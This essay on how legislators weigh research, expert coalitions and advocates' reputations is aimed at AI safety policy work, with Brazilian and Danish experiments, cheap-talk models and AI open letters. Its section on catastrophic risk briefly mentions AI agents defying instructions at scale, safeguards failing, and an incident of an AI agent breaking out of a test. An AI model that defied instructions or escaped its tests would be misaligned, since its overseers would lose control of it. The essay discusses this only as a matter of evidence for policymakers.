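The best evidence on how officials use research once they have it comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments conducted at the conferences of a non-partisan confederation of municipalities.

The first involved 764 local officials, about half of them mayors. Working privately on a tablet, each estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Each official also had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could offer some of them to learn what a study of such a programme had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36. The researchers gave most of them the result regardless of their offer, then asked for a new estimate.

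Statisticians have a rule for this kind of revision, which does for quantities what the likelihood ratio does for probabilities:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study's result

The weight w should be large if the official is unsure of their earlier estimate and the study is precise. In Brazil it averaged about one-third. An official who had expected a gain of 0.40 standard deviations (the usual unit for test scores) and then read that the programme had achieved 0.10 would move to about 0.30. That is right if the official's earlier estimate is twice as precise as the study. Hjort and colleagues did not ask officials how sure they were, so they can't tell whether one-third was too little.

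Individual responses varied widely around the average. About 28% of officials did not change their estimate, 43% moved part of the way towards the study, 13% overshot it and 15% moved in the wrong direction. Some of this variation is due to rounding, because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1. But officials did not show confirmation bias, which would have led them to keep their first opinion when the study contradicted it.

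In the second experiment, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local presenter explained what the letters said and how much they had raised tax payments elsewhere. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the towns to ask whether they were sending reminders. Among towns whose mayors were not invited, 31.7% were sending them.

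Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so Hjort and colleagues in effect divided the difference between invited and uninvited towns, about 4 percentage points, by that share. They estimate that attending raised a town's chance of using reminders by 10.3 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 21 points. Tax officials in the same towns gave much the same answers as their mayors, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

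Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and draw few objections. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation without the research might have worked as well, or that some mayors may simply have learned that such letters existed. For AI advocates, the study suggests that a short, clear briefing sometimes leads to action, at least when the action is easy.

### Can officials tell a strong study from a weak one?

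The Brazilian officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was much too small. One study covered 1,420 children in Colombia and another covered 130 in Jamaica. If the studies had differed only in sample size, officials should have given the Colombian one about 11 times as much weight, relative to their own opinions, as the Jamaican one, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

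Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people in development aid. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly mid-level officials who brief their superiors, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The policymakers expected more from programmes than the researchers did. They were also more confident in their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes.

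All three groups paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges within which a true effect plausibly lies. They also changed their views more when results beat their expectations than when results fell short. Vivalt and Coville simulated how these habits would affect someone who read six studies of a programme to keep children in school. A perfect Bayesian would conclude that the programme raised enrolment by 4.1 percentage points, with an interval 3.2 points wide, while the typical participant would conclude that it raised enrolment by 4.5 points, with an interval 2.2 points wide.

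If the same habit applies to AI, officials may give an alarming test result less weight than an equally solid reassuring one. The Brazilian officials did not favour good news, though, so advocates should not assume this habit is to blame when officials discount their results. People also judged precision better when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent intervals, which is another reason for advocates to report counts of test runs rather than a percentage with a margin of error.

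Experiments have produced mixed results on how readily officials accept weak evidence. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* covers 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. They gave less weight to imprecise estimates, unrepresentative samples and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative.

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more encouraging study by Daniel Bergan and three colleagues. They showed 232 elected local officials in the US either strong or weak evidence for policies that included rent control and stand-your-ground laws. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

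The kind of weakness may explain the difference. Some of Bergan's weak evidence was easy to recognise as weak, such as a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Officials are less likely to notice an unrepresentative sample when the evidence is full of figures. This suggests that a badly designed AI test with impressive numbers could persuade many offices, at least until an opponent explained its flaws.

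Only 232 people took part, from a contact list of more than 15,000, so the sample may favour officials who enjoy reading about research. But the policies in Bergan's study were divisive, and officials still shifted their views. Lee (2022) found something similar in a national survey of US state and local policymakers, who read established expert findings on three policy debates. Members of both parties moved towards the evidence, even when it favoured the other side, and those who started furthest from it moved most.

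That last finding is less surprising than it sounds. If everyone gives the evidence a weight of one-third, an official who starts 30 points away from it moves 10 points, and one who starts 6 points away moves 2. The more distant official is no more open-minded than the other and still ends up further from the evidence. But he does move towards it, while many advocates expect a sceptic to refuse to move.

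### Danish councillors and unwelcome numbers

Danish experiments give more support to the pessimists. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, surveyed 954 local councillors, 39% of all those in the country. They first asked whether public services should be in public or private hands, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later in the survey, some councillors saw invented figures for two schools and had to say which was performing better:

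| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| One school | 107 | 32 |
| The other school | 47 | 9 |

The second school is better, with 84% of parents satisfied against 77% at the first, though the first has more satisfied parents in total. When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of councillors identified the better one, and their politics made no difference.

When one school was public and the other private, councillors' politics strongly affected whether they found the right answer. Across this test and a similar one about road maintenance, 84–98% of the councillors whose politics the right answer most suited found it, compared with 38–61% of those whose politics it least suited. The effect was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons.

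This looks like motivated reasoning, but the responses to the school figures could have an innocent explanation. With so few parents, the 7-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. A councillor who believed that public schools were generally better could reasonably have given that belief more weight than the table. He would have been answering a sensible question, though not quite the one he was asked.

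Another of the Danish experiments makes that explanation harder to accept. Baekgaard and colleagues gave councillors figures on patients' recovery at a public and a private provider, for one type of injury or for three or five. One provider always did better by about 8 or 9 points. With five types of injury the figures cover some 1,600 patients, which makes chance very unlikely, so councillors should have relied less on their general opinions. The paper's regression estimates imply that they did not:

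| Which provider was better | Types of injury shown | Correct among those who would welcome the answer | Correct among those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 1 | 77% | 50% |
| Private | 5 | 92% | 42% |
| Public | 1 | 85% | 46% |
| Public | 5 | 93% | 36% |

More evidence helped the councillors who liked what it showed, but it didn't help the others and may have made them do worse. The gap between the two groups grew by a statistically significant amount only when the private provider did better, so it would be too strong to conclude that more evidence backfires. But nothing in these results suggests that sending a sceptic five reports instead of one would persuade him.

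In a related Danish experiment, researchers tried to make councillors more careful by telling them that they would have to defend their answer to someone who disagreed. Without this warning, the share who correctly read a table on elderly care ranged from 57% when the answer was most unwelcome to 92% when it was most welcome. With the warning, it ranged from 44% to 98%. Ordinary Danes, if anything, became less biased when they had to justify themselves.

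The change came from councillors who had been in office for at least five years. When the figures didn't support their position, they tended to write about something else, such as fairness or local conditions. This finding is tentative because the researchers looked at experience only after seeing the results. A possible explanation is that politicians treat a demand for reasons as the start of a debate.

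### Why some officials move and others don't

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Officials | How divisive the issue was | What they were judging | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian officials, child programme | Not very | Published studies | A private estimate |
| Brazilian mayors, tax reminders | Not very | Published studies | Whether the town acted |
| US local officials | Divisive | Real research and reports | Support for a policy |
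| Danish councillors | Very | Invented figures | Whether they read a table correctly |

Partisanship probably explains some of the difference, because the bias disappeared when the Danish tables didn't mention the public and private sectors. But it can't explain all of it, since American officials shifted their views on rent control and stand-your-ground laws.

The politicians in the experiments also faced different tasks. Baekgaard and colleagues point out that they tested whether councillors could interpret a table, not whether the table changed their general attitudes. The councillors had nothing at stake, because the schools did not exist. A mayor who misjudges a way of collecting taxes loses revenue, so he has a reason to get it right. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, two of the Danish researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, expect evidence to influence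 politicians eventually, because few can stay credible while denying something unambiguous for years.

Privacy may also affect how officials respond to evidence. The Brazilian officials typed their estimates into a tablet, whereas the Danish councillors who became more biased expected to argue their case. An official may accept a fact in private long before he can say so in public. An advocate who confronts a sceptical senator with a damning test result at a televised hearing is asking him to accept it publicly, with no time to prepare. She would do better to show it to him beforehand and give him time to find his own way of explaining a change of position.

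The source matters too, as the comparison of staff and lobbyist briefings suggested. The Brazilian mayors heard about tax letters at a conference run by an organisation they belonged to. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between education programmes. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. That difference is larger than the entire 4.1-point effect in the simulation of six studies.

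Researchers could test how much the source of information about AI matters to legislators by borrowing a design from a Spanish study. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) had two ideologically opposed think tanks, two newspapers and a research institution send local policymakers identical information about a cheap, effective policy, and tracked who adopted it. In an AI version, a conservative think tank, a progressive one and a university could send state legislators the same safety test results. Researchers should record what legislators privately believe about the danger as well as which bills they support.

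### A danger with no track record

Almost everything the officials in these experiments read was about programmes that had been tried, and whose effects researchers had measured among children or taxpayers. Catastrophic AI risk has no past cases from which to calculate a rate, and no government has tested whether an AI safety law prevents such a catastrophe. Advocates therefore can't give legislators the kind of evidence that influenced the Brazilian mayors, and a forecast that puts a percentage on catastrophe isn't a substitute.

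She can divide the claim into steps and bring data on those that have some. Suppose a legislator thinks that a catastrophe requires three things to happen, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents defy instructions on a large scale | 50% | 80% |
| Safeguards fail to stop them | 40% | 60% |
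| The damage is catastrophic | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 10% | 24% |

Tests and incident reports can inform the first two steps. In this example, they raise the legislator's estimate from 10% to 24%, above the 20% he needed to vote for the bill in the earlier examples, even though he has learned nothing directly about catastrophes.

Another legislator might agree with the first on the first two steps but put the third at 5%, because he thinks people would always be able to switch the machines off. The same evidence would raise his overall estimate only from 1% to 2.4%, and the estimate could not exceed 5% even if he became certain of the first two steps. Sending him more test results would waste effort, and he might seem to be ignoring evidence when he is handling it correctly. The advocate has to ask which step he doubts before she chooses what to show him.

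For the last step, an advocate has mainly arguments and expert opinion. Policymakers gave weight to a local expert, which suggests that opinion can count for a lot. But a local expert on schools has seen how programmes work in that place, while no AI expert has seen a catastrophe. A legislator has good reason to rely on AI researchers about what current models do and to be more cautious about their forecasts of human extinction.

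Stories have a similar limit. The account of Robert Williams's arrest described a real event, but a story about AI wiping out humanity is hypothetical. Such a scenario can show a legislator what the advocate means, but not that the outcome is likely. A real incident in which an AI agent broke out of a test is less dramatic, but it bears on the first two steps in the table.

Evidence about the effects of laws will be easier to get than evidence about catastrophes. A state that makes AI companies report incidents could publish how many reports it received, how many of the incidents had previously been kept secret, and how much compliance cost. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found that US education officials prefer studies from places like their own, so a sceptical legislator in Ohio may care more about results from Indiana than from California.

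Until such figures exist, uncertainty may help an advocate who asks for a measure that produces evidence. Vivalt and Coville had 308 of their participants divide money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to that programme and 5.7 points more to further research. This gives some support to the earlier suggestion that a sceptic who rejects a restrictive AI law might still back such a measure.

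## Breadth of a coalition

Legislators cannot determine from data how likely an AI catastrophe is, so they have to rely partly on opinion. Advocates often collect as many opinions as they can, in a letter with hundreds of signatures or a coalition of dozens of groups. How much this should persuade legislators depends on what the participants want and how they came to agree.

### A second adviser

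In the earlier example, an advocate with a bias of 0.1 could tell the legislator only whether a risk was mild or serious, which left the legislator with an expected loss of 0.031. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert, who speaks after the first, and shows that hearing both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. If they are biased in the same direction, the legislator learns no more than he would from the less biased expert alone.

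Suppose the second expert works for an AI company that wants the law to be 0.1 laxer than the legislator does. The advocate says whether the severity is below 0.2, and the company says whether it is above 0.8:

| True severity | Advocate | Company | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | "Mild" | "Not extreme" | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | "Not mild" | "Not extreme" | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to 1 | "Not mild" | "Extreme" | 0.90 |

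Neither side has a reason to lie. At a severity of 0.85, the company would like a law of 0.75. It admits that the risk is extreme because a law of 0.90 is closer to that than a law of 0.50. The legislator's expected loss falls to 0.019. Krishna and Morgan also found that the legislator can sometimes learn everything by letting opposed experts respond to each other.

Two advocates with the same bias can still be useful if neither knows what the other has said. Suppose both want the legislator to think a risk is more severe than it is, and he asks them for an exact figure at the same time and acts on the lower one. If the severity is 0.4 and one advocate says so, the other gains nothing by saying 0.5, because the legislator will still act on 0.4. Saying 0.3 would make him act on a lower figure, which neither advocate wants. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and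 Takahashi, 2008) shows that this kind of arrangement can work however large the two biases are.

This arrangement is fragile, though. If the advocates agree beforehand to say 0.5, both get the law they want. If one speaks after the other, the second can match the first's exaggeration. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, argues that no arrangement of this kind on a single issue works if there is even a small chance that an expert is mistaken. Still, a legislator has good reason to see two safety groups separately, and he learns less from their agreement if they settled on a common message beforehand.

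### Two experts and two issues

Adding a second issue changes the result. Battaglini (2002) showed that two experts can reveal everything about two issues even if both experts are heavily biased.

Ambrus and Takahashi explain the idea with a budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than the policymaker does, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. The policymaker uses the right-wing analyst's report to set the education budget and the left-wing analyst's report to set the military budget, and healthcare gets the rest. Each analyst then controls only a figure she has no reason to misreport.

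In AI, a legislator might be considering testing rules and limits on chip exports. A safety group wants stricter testing than he does but agrees with him about exports, while a chip maker wants freer exports but agrees with him about testing. He should ask the chip maker about testing and the safety group about exports.

This only works under some demanding conditions:

- The two biases can't lie along the same line. If he hears from two safety groups that both want stricter testing and have no other bias, neither can tell him reliably how strict the testing should be.
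- Each expert has to know the facts about the issue in which it has no stake. A safety group may know very little about chip smuggling.
- The legislator has to know which way each expert leans.
- The reports must not conflict with a hard limit. If one analyst recommends 70% of the budget for the military and the other recommends 60% for education, at least one report is false, and the policymaker has to respond somehow. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when biases are large and point in different enough directions, no response keeps both analysts honest.

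Lobbyists seldom volunteer information about their opponents' main concern. Battaglini gives the example of the 1977 House debate on the Clean Air Act, in which environmentalists talked almost entirely about health and their opponents about jobs. By his reasoning, members should have asked the environmentalists about jobs and the car makers about health, if either knew the answer.

### Five endorsers or one source

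The models so far assume that every expert knows the truth. Real experts can be wrong, and consulting several is valuable partly because they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

Suppose a legislator gives a danger a 10% chance of being real, and five organisations endorse a warning about it. Each would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views independently, he can multiply the ratios:

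1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32/9

Suppose a legislator thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each independent endorsement doubles the odds. Five independent endorsements would raise the probability to 78%. If all five endorsers simply repeated the conclusion of one report, their endorsements would count as one piece of evidence and raise it to only 18%. Another 500 endorsers who relied on the same report would not raise it further.

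Usually he won't know which of these is the case, and even a slight suspicion matters a great deal:

| Chance, before they endorse, that all five rely on one source | His belief after all five endorse |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% | 18% |

The belief drops so quickly because five endorsements are much more likely when the organisations share a source, so unanimity is partly evidence that they do. A legislator who began with a 10% suspicion of a shared source should think it 54% likely after seeing all five agree.

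Disagreement can make a coalition more convincing. Suppose four of its five members endorse a warning and the fifth declines. The five can't all have copied the same report, so a legislator can treat their judgments as independent, and his belief in the warning rises to 37%. A legislator who had thought it 50% likely that all five shared a source should find four endorsements more persuasive than five.

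### Signatures on an open letter

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A legislator checking how independently the signatories had reached their judgements would have found several connections. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had been Hinton's doctoral student. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the congressional fellows described earlier, had supported the Center for AI Safety and research groups whose members signed. Most of the signatories had also read the same papers and arguments about systems that nobody had yet built.

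These connections weaken the letter in different ways. A funder may support people because they are already worried, so its grantees agree without any of them having changed their minds. People with the same training may overlook the same things. If all the signatories rely on one experiment, a flaw in it undermines everyone's conclusion. If 300 signatories rely between them on three independent lines of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, their letter should raise a legislator's belief from 10% to 47%. A letter from three people who had each worked on one of those lines should raise it by the same amount.

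However, the signatories did not all have the same interests. Hinton had just left Google and had no product to sell, and the company heads were competitors. This makes a shared financial motive less plausible, but the signatories could still all have made the same mistake.

A letter also leaves out the people who declined. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the fear of extinction, though he had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Bengio. As with ControlAI's messages, the total would mean more if the organisers published how many people they had asked. They could also ask each signatory to write two sentences about what convinced them, without first seeing anyone else's answer. If three hundred answers cited the same two papers, it would be embarrassing, but a legislator would learn that the signatories had relied on much of the same evidence.

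The 2023 statement is now mainly of historical interest. It showed politicians that respected scientists and leaders of AI companies shared the fear of extinction. Legislators in 2026 already know this, so citing the statement again gives them no new evidence.

### Do diverse coalitions get further?

Political scientists have mostly studied whether broad coalitions get what they want, rather than whether anyone believes them. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017), a dissertation that later became a journal article, examined 4,757 bills in Congress from 2005 to 2014. For each bill, Lorenz counted the different industries and causes that the supporting organisations represented and subtracted the number on the opposing side. Adding a second bank to a bill's supporters makes the coalition larger but no more diverse, while adding a church or a trade union makes it both larger and more diverse.

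Lorenz estimates that committees were 9.3% more likely to take up a bill when the diversity of its supporters was one standard deviation above average rather than one below. The same difference in the number of supporters was associated with a 10.8% lower chance. Campaign contributions had no clear relation to whether committees took up a bill.

Lorenz's explanation for the pattern is that committee chairs have little time and don't want to waste it on bills that will fail later. A diverse coalition suggests that a bill can win votes from many kinds of district. Diversity should matter more when the parties share power, since bills then need wider support, and LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* reports that it did. A chair who uses coalitions in this way is judging a bill's political prospects, and may have no opinion on whether the coalition's claims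 are true.

The main difficulty is that good bills attract allies. Suppose chairs pay no attention to coalitions and take up 30% of well-drafted bills and 10% of the rest. Of 100 well-drafted bills, 60 win diverse support, and of 100 others, 20 do. Then:

| Coalition | Well-drafted bills | Other bills | Taken up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 60 | 20 | 18 + 2 | 25% |
| Narrow | 40 | 80 | 12 + 8 | 17% |

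Lorenz found that bills with diverse coalitions do better by 8 percentage points, but the coalitions themselves may have no effect. He controlled for the number of groups lobbying, how evenly they were divided, the number of cosponsors and the sponsor's position in Congress, but he had no measure of a bill's quality.

According to Lorenz, Phinney's book *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) found that diverse coalitions are more likely to form when an issue is prominent, its consequences are uncertain and the contest is close. All three conditions apply to AI regulation in 2026, so advocates may find it unusually easy to recruit unlikely partners, but legislators would then find such partners a little less surprising.

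Studies elsewhere disagree about when diversity helps. Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) compared 122 coalitions on 50 issues in the United Kingdom, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. Diverse coalitions were more successful than uniform ones when many groups lobbied on an issue, and less successful when few did. Junk suggests that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are involved, and that competition makes diverse partners work together better.

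*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that groups had jointly signed on nearly 350 proposed rules of US federal agencies. Agencies, too, favoured coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Coalitions also had more influence when they were larger and when the issue was less prominent, but being bipartisan gave them no such advantage. Officials who write rules don't face voters, which may explain why support from both parties mattered less to them. A related study of groups representing women, racial minorities, Native nations and the poor, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021), found that coalitions with more diverse members tended to have more influence, but that working in a coalition was not in itself associated with greater influence.

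An AI safety group might need different partners at different stages. A broad alliance could help get a much-discussed bill through a congressional committee. When the Commerce Department later writes the technical rules, the group may gain more from the support of engineers, insurers and auditors than from that of a well-known politician from each party.

Members of Congress also cite groups' support to persuade one another. *Cue-Taking in Congress* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig 2019) examined "Dear Colleague" letters, in which House members ask each other to support bills. Letters that cited well-connected interest groups tended to go with more support for the bill. Members presumably choose the groups they cite with care, and a promising bill has more of them to choose from, so, as in Lorenz's study, the groups may not have caused the support. The study still suggests that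 a coalition can help beyond its own meetings with legislators, because a friendly legislator can mention a police association or a chamber of commerce to a colleague who would ignore a letter from an AI safety group.

### What the members agree on

A coalition can grow by asking for less or by being vaguer about what it wants. These approaches have very different effects on what a legislator can learn from the coalition's size.

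Suppose ten groups sign a statement that AI should be safe. Each would sign it 99% of the time if a particular danger were real and 97% of the time if it were not. Together, the ten signatures have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise a legislator's belief that the danger is real from 10% to 12%. Three independent groups endorsing a precise claim, each with a ratio of 2, would raise it from 10% to 47%.

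A recent example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed in November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that dislikes outside testing can sign and later decide that testing isn't appropriate, so a legislator should infer very little from the signatures about what the companies would accept as law. The promise to share alerts is more informative, because outsiders may eventually notice if a company doesn't report a serious incident.

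The October 2025 statement on superintelligence is much more specific. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

Such a list is good evidence that worry about superintelligence is not confined to one political culture, but not about the technology itself, since Bannon and Prince Harry presumably know no more about it than a well-read legislator does. The conditions for lifting the ban are also vague. Someone who wants a pause could sign expecting scientists to agree within two years, and someone who in effect wants a permanent ban could sign expecting them never to agree. Signatures from politicians, such as the UK parliamentarians discussed later, are also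 useful because voters can hold them to what they signed.

A coalition can also be broad and precise if its members want to stop the same thing. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to use a large budget bill to restrict state AI laws for ten years. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and about 260 state legislators objected, along with child-safety groups and musicians who feared AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the restriction from the bill.

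This was a real victory, but the 99 votes overstate the agreement behind it because, as with the five endorsers, they were not all independent judgements. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been negotiating a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, and when she withdrew her support, it had little chance of surviving. Cruz then voted against his own proposal. Once senators expect a measure to lose, they lose goodwill and gain nothing by voting for it, so the later votes are much weaker evidence of agreement than the earlier ones.

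The members of the coalition also had different reasons. Governors were protecting the powers of their states, musicians were protecting their income, and AI safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate dangerous models. They could all support the same vote without agreeing on a single law. Someone who cites the 99 to 1 vote as proof that the Senate fears AI therefore claims too much. Pressure on Congress was far greater by September 2026, but *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do.

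### Whether alliances survive partisanship

Jacobson and colleagues give the best picture of how such alliances come apart. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied the debates behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Almost all the legislators (96%) supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. More specific questions divided them:

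| Share of legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Think social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| See more risk than benefit in police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| See more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 6-point gap between the parties on social and ethical risks could easily be chance, but the 29-point gap on formal regulation is more than three times its standard error.

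Two Colorado bills show how much witnesses can matter. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed or sought large changes to a bill on the use of AI in insurance. Twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, no academics testified, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and only two witnesses, both from the security industry, opposed it. More Republicans voted for this second bill. Jacobson and colleagues also note that it covered schools as well as the police, and that the software's developers had little lobbying experience, so the academics were not the only reason for the difference.

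Twelve groups supported the bill in 2021, but Republican legislators could have expected support from all of them. Support from one chamber of commerce would probably have been more informative than support from a thirteenth civil rights group. An unexpected individual endorser can likewise be more informative than an expected one.

Unlikely allies supported Idaho's 2019 law, which required companies to make public all documents about the software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for insurers who lose business when courts release people without bail, helped to write it. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union gave legislators a separate reason to worry by describing a lawsuit over an algorithm that the state had used in its Medicaid programme.

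The original bill would also have required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed whether such bias existed, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one for openness, a precise rule with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously. An advocate who needs more support for an AI bill could likewise remove the clause that divides her allies, instead of rewriting every clause until nobody objects.

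In Illinois in 2019, both parties supported a law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. But two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report the race of those they interviewed and hired. Jacobson and colleagues call agreement like that of 2019 a possible "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have seen the mild law as a first step towards a stronger one, while Republicans may have hoped it would make a stronger one unnecessary.

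Some of the conditions that helped these early alliances have weakened. AI developers now have experienced lobbyists and large election budgets, and the president has taken a side. But partisan positions can change, as the Republicans who rejected the word "hoax" showed. Alliances will probably last longest when their members want the same rule for different, nonpartisan reasons, as the bail insurers and civil libertarians did in Idaho. Alliances based on a shared dislike of technology companies look weaker, because one party may want to break those companies up and the other to leave the matter to the courts.

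An advocate could look for a pseudo-consensus before a legislator finds it by privately asking each partner to write down the strongest version of the bill it would support and the amendment that would make it leave. If a business group would leave if the bill included penalties, and a civil rights group would leave if it didn't, the coalition agrees on very little beyond the bill's title. A legislator who has received a letter from twenty organisations can phone three of them and ask the same two questions.

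## Reputation built over repeated dealings

A legislator who deals with the same advocate for several years can compare what she told him with what happened, which is more useful than phoning a coalition's members to check one letter. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust an informant whose motives he doesn't know. The informant can make herself credible by consistently giving him accurate and valuable information, but not by saying that she is reliable.

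### What an alarm reveals about the person who raised it

For example, suppose half of all advocates are honest and always know the facts, while the other half are alarmists who say "danger" whatever the facts are. Suppose also that a danger is real 20% of the time, and that the legislator finds out afterwards whether it was.

In 1,000 first meetings, the honest advocates raise 100 alarms, all of them right. The alarmists raise 500, of which 100 happen to be right. So 200 of the 600 alarms are right, and a first alarm should raise the legislator's estimate from 20% to one-third. In the earlier model of a single meeting, he would learn nothing more. Here the facts come out, and he can revise his opinion of the advocate as well:

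- If the alarm was wrong, she is an alarmist, because honest advocates in this example never err.
- If it was right, her reputation stays where it was. Of the 200 correct alarms, 100 came from honest advocates and 100 from alarmists.
- If she said there was no danger, she must be honest, and he can fully believe her next alarm.

A correct warning does not make an advocate more credible, because an alarmist who warned about everything could produce the same list of warnings that came true.

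Real advocates make mistakes. If the honest ones misjudge one case in five, a first alarm raises the legislator's estimate only to 27%, and the facts then affect her reputation like this:

| Her first report | The facts | Chance she is honest, if honest advocates never err | Chance she is honest, if they err one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Danger" | Danger | 50% | 44% |
| "Danger" | No danger | 0% | 17% |
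| "No danger" | Either | 100% | 100% |

One false alarm still hurts an honest advocate's credibility, but it no longer destroys it. She can recover completely by truthfully reporting that the next suspected danger is not real, since an alarmist would never say so. If she had already done that before the false alarm, the legislator would know that the alarm was an honest mistake. Outside the example, alarmists do sometimes reassure people, so no single statement proves that an advocate is honest. But her past reassurances still protect her when she gets an alarm wrong, which gives her another reason to publish reassuring test results.

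### Trust as an investment

Sobel's theory also covers situations in which someone benefits from exploiting a good reputation. Suppose the alarmists in the first version of the example now plan ahead. They will advise the legislator on two issues and want his estimate of the danger to be as high as possible on both.

If the first danger is not real, an alarmist who says "danger" raises the legislator's estimate of it to one-third. He then learns that the alarm was false, so her second alarm leaves his estimate of the second danger at 20%. If she instead says "no danger" on the first issue, his estimate there falls to zero, but her alarm on the second raises his estimate to 100%. She gives up 33 percentage points on the first issue to gain 80 on the second.

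That can't last, because a reassurance would no longer prove honesty if every alarmist gave one. When the two issues matter equally to them, alarmists tell the truth about roughly one in five unreal dangers. An alarm from someone who has previously reassured the legislator then raises his estimate of the chance that the danger is real to 59%, not 100%.

The more the second issue matters to an alarmist, the stronger her incentive to tell the truth about the first. Once the second issue matters at least 7.5 times as much as the first, every alarmist is truthful about the first. All advocates then have the same perfect record, so the legislator can't use it to judge whom to trust on the second.

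Earlier theorists found the same pattern when advisers have imperfect information. In Morris's (2001) summary of their work in *Political Correctness*, an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's will sometimes tell the truth to build her reputation and sometimes lie to exploit it. The lies harm the listener, but he gets accurate information while she is building her reputation.

A legislator should look at how an advocate behaved when the advocate stood to gain by lying. If an AI safety group has always been right about how many data centres a state has, that shows little about its honesty, since it had no reason to mislead anyone. Admitting a flaw in its own bill during the week of the vote would show more.

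### Why honest advisers hold back

In the second version of the example, a correct alarm lowered the advocate's reputation from 50% to 44%. Morris shows that this is a general problem. In his model, an adviser either shares the decision maker's goals or always wants more of some policy, and only the adviser knows which. Whenever the advice is informative, an adviser who always wants more recommends an increase more often than one who shares the decision maker's goals. Recommending an increase therefore lowers an adviser's reputation, even if the facts prove her right.

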